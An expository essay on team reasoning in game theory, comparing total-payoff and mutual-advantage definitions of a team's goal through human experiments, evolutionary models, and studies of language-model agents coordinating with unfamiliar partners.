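In Sugden's terms, a team reasoner who intends each member's benefit promotes the members' common interests, while one who intends the team's benefit promotes its collective interest. The distinction doesn't obviously change what people do. Two players who cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma act the same way whether they aim for 2 each or a total of 4.

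But an intention also involves what someone would do if circumstances changed. If player B's payoff from keeping were slightly higher in Sugden's Trust Game, she would keep if she were pursuing the collective interest, but would still return if she were pursuing her and A's common interests. Player A therefore has a practical reason to care which intention she has, even if he has only seen her in games where both lead to the same action.

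When B returns, she gets 2 although she could have had 5. In Sugden's view, a team reasoner in B's position regards this as her part in a practice that benefits both players, and she expects to share in the benefit. She doesn't think of it as a sacrifice for some social end, or as serving a goal that transcends her private interests. This is believable for B. Column can't think of his 0 in the same way unless the roles rotate, so that the rule that gives him 0 today will give him 5 on another occasion.

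### Why join at all?

The philosopher Katharine Browne asked a more basic question in the title of her 2018 paper, *Why Should We Team Reason?* Someone who doesn't yet identify with a team can ask what reason she has to join it. If the team maximises the total payoff, Column's own interests give him no reason to join.

A team that seeks mutual advantage can offer Column more. Mutual cooperation gives him 2, and he would get 1 if both players reasoned as individuals. But if he expects Row to cooperate anyway, he can get 3 by defecting, so he does best if Row reasons as a team member and he does not. The requirement that everyone gain therefore explains why each member should be glad that the team exists, but not why they should do their part. Karpus and Gold see the same difficulty in Gauthier's theory of rational cooperation.

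Some theorists reject the demand for a self-interested answer. Nicholas Bardsley pointed out that a person who wonders whether to ask "What am I to do?" or "What are we to do?" has already adopted the first-person singular. Sugden thinks people can choose to endorse team reasoning, but he agrees with Bacharach that instrumental rationality can't assess the choice. Elizabeth Anderson holds that morality requires us to identify with a community that includes all our narrower groups, which she equates with Kant's Kingdom of Ends. She admits she has no argument that rationality requires this identification.

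These replies work against someone who assumes that self-interest is the only standard. But Column can accept that both points of view are open to him and still ask why he should take the one from which he loses. This seems to be a moral question, and the coin is a reasonable answer to it only where roles actually vary.

There may also be an evolutionary explanation of why people join. In *The long-term viability of team reasoning*, Amadae and Lempert (2015) ask whether team reasoners, who may sacrifice their own interests, could survive among individual reasoners. In their model, randomly matched people play one-off games, some of them Hi-Lo and the rest Prisoner's Dilemmas. Team reasoners maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, so they choose Hi in Hi-Lo and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Individual reasoners always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choose Hi only some of the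 time. The type with the higher average payoff becomes more common.

In one of their examples, the Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs of Sugden's Dilemma Game. In Hi-Lo, matching on Hi pays each player 1, matching on Lo pays 0 and a mismatch costs each player 1. Individual reasoners choose Hi half the time. An individual reasoner who joins a population of team reasoners scores 1 more than they do in each Prisoner's Dilemma and, on average, 1 less in each game of Hi-Lo. Team reasoners can therefore keep individual reasoners out if more than half of the games are Hi-Lo. If 60 per cent are, team reasoners take over the whole population if they start as more than about 56 per cent of it.

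This is a partial answer to Radzvilas's argument that evolution would eliminate people who play joint actions that aren't equilibria. Such people can survive losses in some games if they gain enough in others. But the result depends heavily on how badly individual reasoners coordinate. If individual reasoners chose Hi 90 per cent of the time, about as often as people do in experiments, more than 83 per cent of the games would have to be Hi-Lo for the result to hold.

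The model also does not favour either definition, since both lead to Hi and to cooperation in these games. They lead to different choices in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose this game replaces the symmetric one, chance assigns the roles, and individual reasoners again choose Hi half the time. Total-maximisers average 2.5 among themselves, and an individual reasoner who joins them averages 3 (5 as Row and 1 as Column). People who always cooperate average 2, and an individual reasoner among them averages 4 (5 as Row and 3 as Column). Total-maximisers are harder to exploit, so they can keep individual reasoners out if more than a third of the games are Hi-Lo, whereas those who always cooperate need more than two-thirds. These averages assume that everyone plays both roles equally often, so they do not apply to a team reasoner who is always Column.

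## What people and AI agents treat as the team's goal in experiments

Researchers have good evidence that people sometimes act as a team, but much less evidence about what the team is trying to achieve. Many of their experiments use what Colman and Gold call common-interest games, in which one outcome pays every player more than any other outcome does. Both definitions normally recommend that outcome.

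To tell the definitions apart, we need a game like the Three-Project Game, where X (10, 4) has the largest total and Z (6, 6) the largest mutual advantage. But a player may choose Z without trying to maximise mutual advantage, either because she dislikes unequal payoffs or because an equal split stands out and she expects her partner to notice it too. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives a similar reason why most experiments on what stands out to players have varied the options' labels instead of their payoffs. People may want equality or efficiency for its own sake, but they are unlikely to care what an option is called.

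Experimenters also control how much money people get but not how much they want it. The calculations below treat money as payoffs and measure a player's advantage as how much they get above the least they could get in the game.

### Choosing what is best for the pair

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, asked 81 people, most of them students, to play five games for money with an anonymous partner. This is one of the games, with payoffs in pounds:

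| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D | Player 2 chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses C | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| Player 1 chooses E | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (E, E), though both players would be better off at (C, C). The same is true of the other four games. In every game more than half of the players chose C, from 53 per cent in this one to 86 per cent in another. Between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. In the game above, a player who expected their partner to choose C could have got £9 instead of £8 by choosing D, so these players don't seem to have been maximising their own money.

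The result is hard to explain if people always play the equilibrium, but we can't infer the team's goal from it, because (C, C) has both the largest total and the largest mutual advantage in all five games. Sugden's criterion is even less informative. Each player can guarantee herself £5 in the game above, so (E, E) is also a mutually beneficial practice, as it is in three of the other four games.

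The choices may not even be evidence of team reasoning, because people tend to assume that others will choose as they do. If a player thinks her partner will match whatever she picks, she only has to compare £8, £7 and £6, and she will choose C for her own benefit. This would also explain why most people who chose C expected their partner to do the same. A better test would be a game in which the best joint action requires the players to do different things, since a player couldn't find her part by assuming her partner will copy her.

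The same 81 people had already made four choices that came with a story. Each option gave some money to the player and some to her partner, so each player received what she gave herself plus what her partner gave her. In a story about collecting for charity, the cooperative option was £5 for yourself and £6 for your friend, and the other was £6 and £4. Each player would get £11 if both cooperated and £10 if neither did. In a story about a prize draw, the cooperative option was the same but the other was £6 and £2, so mutual cooperation earned each player £3 more instead of £1 more. Yet 59 per cent cooperated in the charity story and only 23 per cent in the prize draw.

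So the story seems to have affected whether people acted as a team, which fits Bacharach's idea that whether a person identifies with a group depends on how they see the situation. Three of the four stories also had an option that split the money equally but gave both players less, such as £3 each in the charity story. Only 5 to 16 per cent of people chose it.

### Larger totals and more equal outcomes

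Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people who can't communicate often coordinate on a fair outcome because it stands out. López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss tested this in *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?* with 126 students in Madrid. Each student played six games once, without learning what anyone else had chosen, and was paid for one of them. Every game had two equilibria, one more equal than the other. The table shows which equilibrium has the larger total, which has the larger mutual advantage, and which gives more to the player who gets less.

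| More equal equilibrium | Less equal equilibrium | Larger total | Larger mutual advantage | Higher lowest payoff | Players who chose the more equal one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110 | 75, 140 | More equal | More equal | More equal | 77% |
| 120, 120 | 90, 160 | Less equal | More equal | More equal | 83% |
| 90, 90 | 110, 100 | Less equal | Less equal | Less equal | 60% |
| 115, 115 | 120, 105 | More equal | More equal | More equal | 71% |
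| 120, 100 | 190, 95 | Less equal | Less equal | More equal | 60% |
| 40, 40 | 90, 100 | Less equal | Less equal | Less equal | 37% |

The two definitions give different goals only in the game in the second row. In that game, (90, 160) has the higher total payoff, 250 against 240, but (120, 120) has the higher mutual advantage, 50 against 25. Most players chose their part of (120, 120), including 79 per cent of those who would have got 160 in the other equilibrium.

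Self-interest would lead to the same choices, so this is weaker evidence for the mutual-advantage definition than it looks. If Row tries for (120, 120) and Column doesn't, she gets 85, only 5 less than the 90 she would have got by matching him. If she tries for (90, 160) and Column doesn't, she gets 80 instead of 120. Trying for (120, 120) is therefore better for her unless she is at least eight-ninths sure that Column will go for the other equilibrium. Column can work this out, so he should try for (120, 120) too.

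In the third and fifth games, most players did not choose the outcome that both definitions recommend. Caution may explain this too. Each player in the third game could guarantee herself 90 by choosing her part of (90, 90), but would get 0 if she tried for (110, 100) alone. In the fifth game, Row could guarantee herself 120.

A simpler goal, making the lowest payoff as high as possible, fits the choices better than either definition. It matches the majority's choice in five of the six games, compared with four for maximising mutual advantage and three for maximising the total. Pursuing this goal requires comparing one player's money directly with the other's, which Karpus and Radzvilas wanted to avoid but which strangers can easily do when the payoffs are in euros. However, risk dominance also matches the majority's choice in five games. It selects the equilibrium where the product of the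 players' losses from switching alone is larger, and a player can follow it without caring about anyone else. Six games are too few to tell whether players shared a goal or were just being cautious.

López-Pérez and colleagues also looked for the rule that best fitted each person's six choices. When they allowed for seven rules, equality was the best fit for 26 per cent of people and the largest total for only 10 per cent. After a second experiment, they concluded that people choose the more equal outcome less often if the alternative has a larger total, and more often if the alternative is very unequal. People may therefore be weighing the total against equality. A team payoff function could represent this, but it couldn't be the plain sum or the smallest advantage.

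### Equality as a way to avoid a tie

People might also choose an equal outcome because they have no other way to coordinate. Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2015), in *The Focality of Dominated Compromises in Tacit Coordination Situations*, tested this with 380 people, who each made one decision. In one version, two players each chose from three divisions of money: £6 and £7, £7 and £6, or £X each. If their choices differed, both got nothing. In the other version, the researchers removed the £7 and £6 division, leaving only one unequal division.

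| Equal amount, £X | Chose it when both unequal divisions were available | Chose it when only £6 and £7 was available |
|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 100% | 86% |
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 38% | 7% |

When X was 5, both players would have been better off with either unequal division than with £5 each. Most people still chose £5 each if there were two unequal divisions, but not if there was only one. A dislike of inequality alone can't explain this difference, because it would have given people the same reason to choose £5 each in both versions.

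A team that allows for failure to coordinate would behave this way under either definition. If each player guesses between the two unequal divisions, they match half the time and get £3.25 each on average, so £5 for certain is better for both. The same reasoning favours Lo in the expanded version of Hi-Lo with two indistinguishable Hi options. Karpus and Radzvilas preferred to keep such reasoning out of the team's goal, but many people evidently use it when nothing else distinguishes the best options.

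The results for £6 each are a useful test of the mutual-advantage measure. When all three divisions are available, each has a mutual advantage of 86, because the extra pound that one player could get does not count towards it. The two unequal divisions total £13, against £12 for the equal one. All 18 people who played this version chose £6 each. They may have been breaking a tie in mutual advantage, or trying to maximise the total while allowing for the chance of a mismatch.

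When the only alternative to £6 each was £6 for one player and £7 for the other, 60 per cent chose the unequal split, which gave one player an extra pound at no cost to the other. The other 40 per cent chose £6 each, including eight of the 20 people who would have received the extra pound. A Paretian team would not choose £6 each if it could be sure of coordinating. Some of these players may have wanted equality, and others may have expected their partner to want it.

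People accepted more inequality when both players gained from it. In another version, where the choice was between £5 each and a division of £6 and £9, 86 per cent chose the unequal division. Both definitions recommend that choice, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept a similar inequality if it left one player with less.

### When a small conflict disrupts coordination

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich studied people who had to choose the same option without communicating but could use the options' names as a clue. When both players received the same amount for matching, a conspicuous name usually helped them coordinate. When their payoffs differed even slightly, the names lost much of their effect and players often failed to match.

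These games resembled Bach or Stravinsky, where neither definition favours one way of matching over the other. A team reasoner should therefore be willing to use the name to choose between them. Since people often did not do this, many had probably stopped reasoning as a team once their interests diverged.

The instructions in the *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* asked people to imagine that they had a partner in games such as one about meeting at a Chicago skyscraper. They might have tried harder in a real game with more to gain. But Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes didn't improve coordination when payoffs were unequal. People matched about as often as they would have by playing the mixed equilibrium, or by each assuming that the other was thinking slightly less far ahead. Parravano and Poulsen conclude that whether people reason as a team depends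 crucially on whether the payoffs are symmetric.

This makes the team's goal hard to study. The two definitions recommend different joint actions only when the players' interests conflict, which is when people seem least likely to reason as a team. If the first player in the Three-Project Game chose X, we couldn't tell whether she wanted the largest total or just her own 10. The second player's choices are more informative, since he gets 4 from X and more from each of the other projects. But he might choose X because he expected his partner to insist on it.

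Expectations also vary between populations. The Santa Fe Institute describes a study, led by the economist Matthew O. Jackson, in which people in India and the United States chose how to divide a reward. They received it only if their choices matched. The two groups used different strategies and were poor at predicting each other's. Even if students in one country usually chose Z, researchers couldn't assume that people elsewhere would choose it or expect others to.

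### Trades that always raise the total

Isoni and colleagues ran an experiment to study the Principle of Mutual Benefit, under which people who have entered an interaction voluntarily should follow its normal practice. In the experiment, someone who wanted the largest total payoff would behave very differently from someone who wanted both people to gain.

In their game, an owner has a good that is worth nothing to her and between £9.50 and £13.50 to a buyer. The price is between £3 and £11, and delivery costs the owner between £0.50 and £4.50. Both know the price, but only the buyer knows what the good is worth to him, and only the owner knows the delivery cost. They trade only if both choose to enter. Chance determines whether both must complete the trade or one must go first, leaving the other free to cheat. A player who would be able to cheat knows this before deciding whether to enter.

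Delivery always raises the total payoff by at least £5, but an honest trade may leave one player worse off. For example, if the price is £3 and delivery costs the owner £4.50, the owner loses £1.50.

A player who cared only about the total would always enter, even if she expected to be cheated, because entering can raise the total but can't lower it. If the buyer cheats, he still receives the good, so the total rises as much as in an honest trade. If the owner cheats, she keeps the buyer's money and the total doesn't change.

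The researchers recruited 204 people, who played 60 rounds in groups of four, making 6,120 encounters. The table compares their behaviour with what three motives would predict. The third motive is to follow self-interest before entering and the Principle of Mutual Benefit afterwards.

| Player's situation | Own money | Largest total | Mutual benefit | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't cheat, would lose from honest trade | Stay out | Enter | Stay out | At least 97% stayed out |
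| Can cheat, would lose from honest trade | Enter and cheat | Enter | Stay out | 50–59% stayed out |
| Can cheat, would gain from honest trade | Enter and cheat | Enter, and deliver if she is the owner | Enter and trade honestly | Over 90% entered, and 32–42% then traded honestly |

The first row is strong evidence that these people weren't trying to maximise the total, although it fits self-interest as well as mutual benefit. The second row is more revealing, because neither self-interest nor a wish for the largest total explains why players stayed out. By doing so, they gave up money they could have made by cheating and prevented a trade that would have raised the total. Those who did enter in this situation seem to have wanted to cheat, because they completed only 3 of the 41 trades that went ahead.

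Still, a player could stay out because she dislikes cheating, without thinking of herself and the other player as a team. Honesty also became less common with experience. Owners who could cheat but would gain from an honest trade delivered 55 per cent of the time in the first 20 rounds and 31 per cent in the last 20. Buyers in the same position paid 40 per cent of the time in the first 20 rounds and 26 per cent in the last 20.

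The difference between owners and buyers could reflect concern for the total, since an owner's delivery creates the gain from trade, whereas a buyer's payment only moves money from one player to the other. But it could also arise because honesty cost owners less. They never had to spend more than £4.50 on delivery, while a buyer might have to pay £11.

Players who had the chance to cheat took it equally often in both markets. Such chances were rarer in one market, so more of its trades ended honestly (70 per cent, against 43 per cent in the other). The researchers had expected people to be more honest where honest trade was more common. They suggest that people may have learned a single norm for both markets.

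The experiment shows that strangers don't treat the total payoff as their common goal when they think of themselves as trading. People who already belong to a team might behave differently. For example, a woman might gladly pass something on to a sister who values it more, even at a small loss to herself.

### Dividing money without having to coordinate

López-Pérez and colleagues cite several experiments, by Kritikos and Bolle, Charness and Rabin, and Engelmann and Strobel, in which one person decided alone how to divide money and so didn't have to guess what anyone else would do. In these experiments, concern for the total payoff was sometimes stronger than concern for equality. By contrast, *Compromise or Alternation?* reports that in earlier research on coordination with unequal payoffs, players tended to favour fairer but less efficient outcomes.

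These findings may be compatible. People might prefer a larger total when they can simply choose it, but settle on an equal division when they need a partner to make the same choice. If so, equal outcomes in coordination games would be poor evidence that people want their team to maximise mutual advantage.

A researcher could test this by having people play the Three-Project Game in pairs and then asking each person to choose a project for two strangers. The second task would remove both self-interest and the need to coordinate. People who chose Z in both tasks would probably care about how the worse-off player does. Those who chose Z with a partner but X for the strangers would seem to have used equality to coordinate. The second task would still show only what someone thinks is best for other people, which may differ from what she would want for her own team.

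Some evidence suggests that equality matters to people even when they could coordinate on something more productive. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* describes an experiment in which pairs had to contribute enough to reach a threshold. When one partner's contributions were more productive, the pair could have earned more in total if that partner had contributed more. Instead, partners tended to settle quickly on equal contributions. Even players who would have benefited from the more productive arrangement went along with contributing equally.

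This counts against the idea that people simply maximise the total, but it doesn't clearly support Karpus and Radzvilas's measure. Equal contributions don't necessarily give the partners equal shares of what each could have gained. People may have been following a rule about doing one's fair share of the work, which isn't part of either definition.

### Language models

Stastny and colleagues chose the goals of the trained agents they studied. Nobody sets a language model's goal so directly, so we have to infer it from the model's choices, as we do with people. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play one-off games, about 53,000 times in all. Each model knew it was playing with copies of itself and couldn't communicate with them.

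The researchers scored each pair of players by the sum of their payoffs. A score of 1 means the largest possible total, 0 means the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 means the smallest possible total. The results therefore measure success by the aggregate definition of the team's goal. If we scored the Three-Project Game this way, with the lowest-total equilibrium as the zero point, two players who chose X would score 1, while two who chose Z would score only 0.81 even though they had maximised their mutual advantage.

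The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, usually scored well above 0 in two-player games. Gemini reached the largest total in five of the seven types of game. But in most of these games the total and mutual advantage favour the same outcome, so we can't tell from the scores which one a model was pursuing. The researchers also told each model to maximise its own reward. A model that knows its partner is a copy can reason that the two will probably choose alike, and so cooperate for its own benefit. That reasoning was only one possible explanation of why people cooperate, but the assumption that both players will choose alike is very reasonable for two copies of the same model.

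Results were worse in Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 there and in two other types of game, and one smaller model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88. If the two ways of matching paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), GPT's copies would have matched between 72 and 79 per cent of the time, and Gemma's only about 6 per cent. Two copies that each choose their own preferred option will never match in this game.

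We can't tell from that failure which team goal the models had, or whether they had one, because even two copies with identical goals would need some further clue to choose between the two ways of matching. Sinishaw and colleagues found that a model's size didn't predict how well it did.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people. Some of the tasks came from experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players only had to choose the same answer from a list. When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they missed some cultural clues. Every match was equally good for both players, so these tasks test whether players can find a common answer, not what they think a team should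 aim for.

Their Bargaining Table game involves a real conflict. Two players sit at a nine-by-nine board with several disks on it, and each says who should get each disk. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The researchers paired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-oss with choices that university students had made in an earlier study, and tried different prompts. These are the average payoffs for three of them:

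| Model and prompt | Student | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, standard | 18.81 | 28.47 | 47.28 |
| GPT-oss-20B, "cooperative" | 18.10 | 29.93 | 48.03 |
| GPT-oss-20B, "greedy" | 15.00 | 25.25 | 40.25 |
| GPT-oss-120B, standard | 32.03 | 28.53 | 60.56 |
| GPT-oss-120B, "cooperative" | 32.89 | 29.10 | 61.99 |
| GPT-oss-120B, "greedy" | 31.51 | 27.32 | 58.83 |

Aharon and colleagues use the total as their measure of social welfare. But in this game the total depends only on the number and value of the disks the players disagree about. If they agree on every disk, the total is the same whether they share the disks equally or give them all to one player. Of the two goals, only maximising mutual advantage gives the team a reason to divide the disks as evenly as possible.

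Whether the "cooperative" prompt improved the smaller model's results depends on whether we judge by the total payoff or by the payoff of whoever did worse. The prompt raised the total slightly, from 47.28 to 48.03, but lowered the student's payoff from 18.81 to 18.10. These differences are small and may be due to chance. For the larger model, the "cooperative" prompt had the best result of the three by both measures.

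The larger model's payoffs were also much closer to the students', but this doesn't show that an even division was its goal. A natural way to play is to give each disk to the nearest player, which can produce fairly even payoffs when neither player is aiming for them. A better test would use boards where this rule gives one player most of the value, and check whether the model departs from the rule.

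The students in that comparison had made their choices before the model was involved, so their behaviour isn't evidence of how people treat an AI partner. Jurgis Karpus and other colleagues studied this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). People expected an AI to be about as cooperative as a human partner, but they cooperated with it less and were more willing to exploit it. They apparently had some assurance that the AI would do its part and still didn't do theirs. Someone who doesn't identify with the pair has no team goal to apply, so these results can't support one definition over the other. To learn what goal people would give a team that included an AI, researchers would first have to find people willing to join one.

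## Which definition an AI agent should use when unsure of its partner's

When developers train AI agents together on one shared reward, they decide whether the team should maximise its total payoff or its mutual advantage, so the agents don't have to. The question arises when an agent meets a stranger that someone else has built. Sinishaw and colleagues mention research on "other-play", which examines how well agents can coordinate when they can't rely on reasoning alike, for instance because they have learned different conventions.

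The agents in this section may be sure that their partners belong to the team and still not know what those partners think the team should do. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoners, by contrast, are unsure whether their partners belong to the team.

### How sure the agent has to be

Suppose an agent in the Three-Project Game thinks its partner will choose X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. If the agent values the total, choosing X is worth 14*p* and Z is worth 12(1 − *p*), so it should choose X when *p* is above 6/13, or about 0.46. If it values mutual advantage, X is worth 40*p* and Z is worth 60(1 − *p*), so it should choose X when *p* is above 0.60.

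The agent's own definition therefore affects its choice only when *p* is between 0.46 and 0.60, so predicting the partner matters more than having the right view of the team's goal. If the agent is 70 per cent sure that its partner will choose X, it should choose X under either definition, and if it is 70 per cent sure of Z, it should choose Z.

But an agent that knows nothing about its partner might set *p* at 0.5, which is inside the band. If two such agents have different definitions, one chooses X, the other chooses Z, and both get nothing. This can persist in a population where half the agents value the total, half value mutual advantage, and each acts on its own definition. Every agent correctly expects X half the time, so none has a reason to change. Yet half of their meetings fail, and the average total is 6.5. It would be 12 if everyone chose Z and 14 if everyone chose X, and agents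 of both kinds would prefer either convention to the current mix.

In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where Row gets 5 by defecting alone, the agent's own definition matters over a much wider range. The table gives the thresholds when we average either the total or the mutual advantage over what the partner might do.

| The agent's position | If it values the total | If it values mutual advantage |
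|---|---|---|
| Either player in the Three-Project Game | Choose X if the partner is over 46% likely to | Choose X if the partner is over 60% likely to |
| Row in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect if Column is over 50% likely to cooperate | Defect only if Column is under 25% likely to cooperate |
| Column in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma | Always cooperate | Cooperate if Row is over 50% likely to |

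Even if Row correctly predicts that Column will cooperate, it still has to decide whether the team would rather have (5, 0) or (2, 2). A prediction is more useful to Column, at least if Column values mutual advantage. Below its threshold of 50 per cent, Column could also expect to get less from cooperating than the 1 it can guarantee itself.

### Minimising the worst regret

An agent that can't estimate *p* might try to limit its worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent achieves and the best it could have achieved with the same partner.

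| | Regret if the partner chooses X | Regret if the partner chooses Z | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: choose X | 0 | 12 | **12** |
| Total: choose Z | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Mutual advantage: choose X | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Mutual advantage: choose Z | 40 | 0 | **40** |

An agent that values the total would again choose X, because it has more to lose by missing a match there, and one that values mutual advantage would again choose Z for the same reason. Two agents with different definitions therefore still fail to match.

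The agents can roughly halve their worst regret by randomising. The agent that values the total should choose X with probability 0.54, and the one that values mutual advantage with probability 0.40. But they would then match only 49 per cent of the time, and even two agents that valued the total would match only about half the time.

Researchers on ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement, use regret in a similar way. *ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent with competent partners chosen to make its regret as large as possible. According to the paper, an agent could reduce its worst regret to zero only by making the best response to every partner. An agent can approach this in a long game by watching what its partner does, but in a single play of the Three-Project Game it has to choose before seeing any of its partner's moves.

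*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) also considers maximising the worst-case payoff, and proves that a policy prepared for a limited set of partners keeps most of its guarantee with similar enough partners. Maximising the worst case doesn't help here either, because X and Z both have a worst case of 0. These methods help an agent pursue a given objective with unknown partners, but someone still has to choose the objective.

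### Choosing a definition is a coordination game too

The two agents' designers could try to settle in advance which definition the agents use. Suppose each designer gives their agent a definition and the agents then play the Three-Project Game.

| | Second designer chooses the total | Second designer chooses mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First designer chooses the total | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |
| First designer chooses mutual advantage | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

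Both designers want their agents to use the same definition, but the first prefers total payoff and the second prefers mutual advantage. This is another version of Bach or Stravinsky, so the designers face the same problem their agents had. They would need a standard for choosing between the definitions, and they could disagree about that too.

The conflict disappears if the designers don't know which position their agents will have, each position is equally likely, and the payoffs belong to the positions. Each designer then expects 7 from agreeing on total payoff and 6 from agreeing on mutual advantage, which makes the choice a Hi-Lo game with total payoff as Hi. This is a good argument for total payoff among designers whose agents will take both sides equally often, such as agents that buy as often as they sell, but a company whose agent always represents the junior partner has no reason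 to accept it.

Economists have studied a more formal version of this choice, called meta-bargaining, in which each player names a bargaining solution as their strategy. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) allowed only solutions that met certain conditions, including efficiency and symmetry. If the players named different solutions, a procedure repeatedly narrowed the range of possible agreements. Naming Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, was always an equilibrium. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) reached a similar result for any number of players, without restricting which solutions they could name.

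These results depend on the procedure for handling disagreement. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure could produce inefficient outcomes, and proposed a modified one that led to the same conclusions. Two designers who accepted such a procedure would have a strong reason to choose Nash's solution. But strangers haven't accepted one, and in the Three-Project Game they get 0 if their choices conflict, with no procedure for reaching a compromise.

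### Matching the likeliest partner

The thresholds suggest a simple policy of predicting what the partner will do and matching it. In the Three-Project Game, this works if the prediction is right and only one agent adapts. If both adapt, they can again choose different projects, because the agent that values the total switches to Z while the one that values mutual advantage switches to X.

The agent often won't have to predict which definition its partner uses. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in safety-related scenarios based on six well-known games, compares three standards: the total, the lowest payoff and the Nash product. They select the same outcomes in 90 per cent of its scenarios and differ only in Chicken. They may agree less often in the situations agents will meet than in the benchmark's games, because they are more likely to select different outcomes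 in asymmetric bargaining.

When the definitions differ, there is some evidence about which one language models are likely to favour. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeats with AI agents an experiment in which groups of people chose a principle of fairness. The same principle won in 29 of 33 AI groups and 23 of 34 human groups. The individual agents' preferences also moved towards maximising average income, whichever language they used. This makes the total a reasonable first guess for a partner built on a language model. But the results varied with how the researchers set up the agents, and agents working in Spanish disagreed more than those in English or Mandarin. The groups also had a discussion first, unlike strangers in a one-off game.

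In a repeated game, an agent can learn from its partner's behaviour. Stastny and colleagues added this ability to the tit-for-tat agents whose failures they had reported in 2021. The original agents each had one acceptable welfare function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes for the pair. Each new agent had a set of them and began with one. If its partner's behaviour fitted another function in the set, the agent drew again at random from the set. It punished its partner only if the behaviour fitted none of the functions.

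The table shows how pairs scored in the coin-collecting game. A score of 1 is the best possible by at least one of the two functions, and 0 is complete failure.

| | Other agent: total | Other agent: total with a penalty for inequality | Other agent: can use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| One agent: total with a penalty for inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
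| One agent: can use either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairs did badly. When the agents swapped definitions, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.92, probably because they had different positions in the game. If the agent that gains less from cooperation wants to even things out, it takes coins for itself and its partner punishes it. If that agent cares only about the total, it never takes those coins, so its partner has no reason to punish it. The result therefore depends on which agent has which definition, as it does in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

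Letting one agent use either function largely fixed the bad pairing, raising its score to 0.69 or 0.91 depending on which agent was flexible. In the repeated version of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. But each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and the researchers had supplied a short list of functions to choose from, whereas a real agent would have to work out both the rewards and the possible functions.

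Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. If one agent can accept either function and its partner accepts only one, they end up using the partner's. Suppose that agents play the Three-Project Game many times, and that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on X or Z. Ignoring the first few rounds, their average payoffs are:

| | Second agent insists on Z | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
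| First agent insists on X | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| First agent is flexible | 6, 6 | 8, 5 |

This is a game of Chicken between the designers. Each does best by building a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, but both get nothing if they both build stubborn ones. Simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) produced the same pattern in Battle of the Sexes. Two stubborn agents, which never changed their behaviour, both ended up with 0, while a stubborn agent got its preferred outcome against every agent that learned.

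Stastny and colleagues argue that designers can't entirely avoid this trade-off. If each definition selects an equilibrium, an agent that insists on its own definition against a partner that insists on another can't do better than by adopting its partner's, because no player can gain by departing from an equilibrium alone. In the Three-Project Game, a first player that insists on the total against a partner that insists on mutual advantage can therefore get at most 6, and its partner at most 4. To do better against a range of partners, an agent has to stop playing its part of an equilibrium, which lets others exploit it.

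Language models can also adapt to a partner over time. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), agents played repeated games without knowing the payoffs at first. The method that did best in all five games had each agent infer its partner's strategy and respond to it. Near the end of 200 rounds, it scored 78.6 per cent in Battle of the Sexes and 72.7 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the prompts specified which course of play was cooperative, so the agents didn't have to resolve a disagreement about what cooperation meant.

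To match its partner's definition in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, Column must accept 0 if it concludes that Row values the total, and Row must give up 3 if it concludes that Column seeks mutual advantage. A designer is unlikely to want its agent to accept 0 whenever its partner seems to value the total, because a selfish Row would behave the same way as one that does.

### Acting only where both definitions agree

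A more cautious agent could limit itself to joint actions that both definitions accept. If this means actions that are *best* under both, the Three-Project Game has none, so the agent would have nothing to choose. If it means actions that raise the total and give both players more than they can guarantee themselves, X, Y and Z all qualify, and the agent would still need another way to choose among them.

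It does better in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome that passes both tests. The outcome where only Row defects fails because Column gets less than it can guarantee itself.

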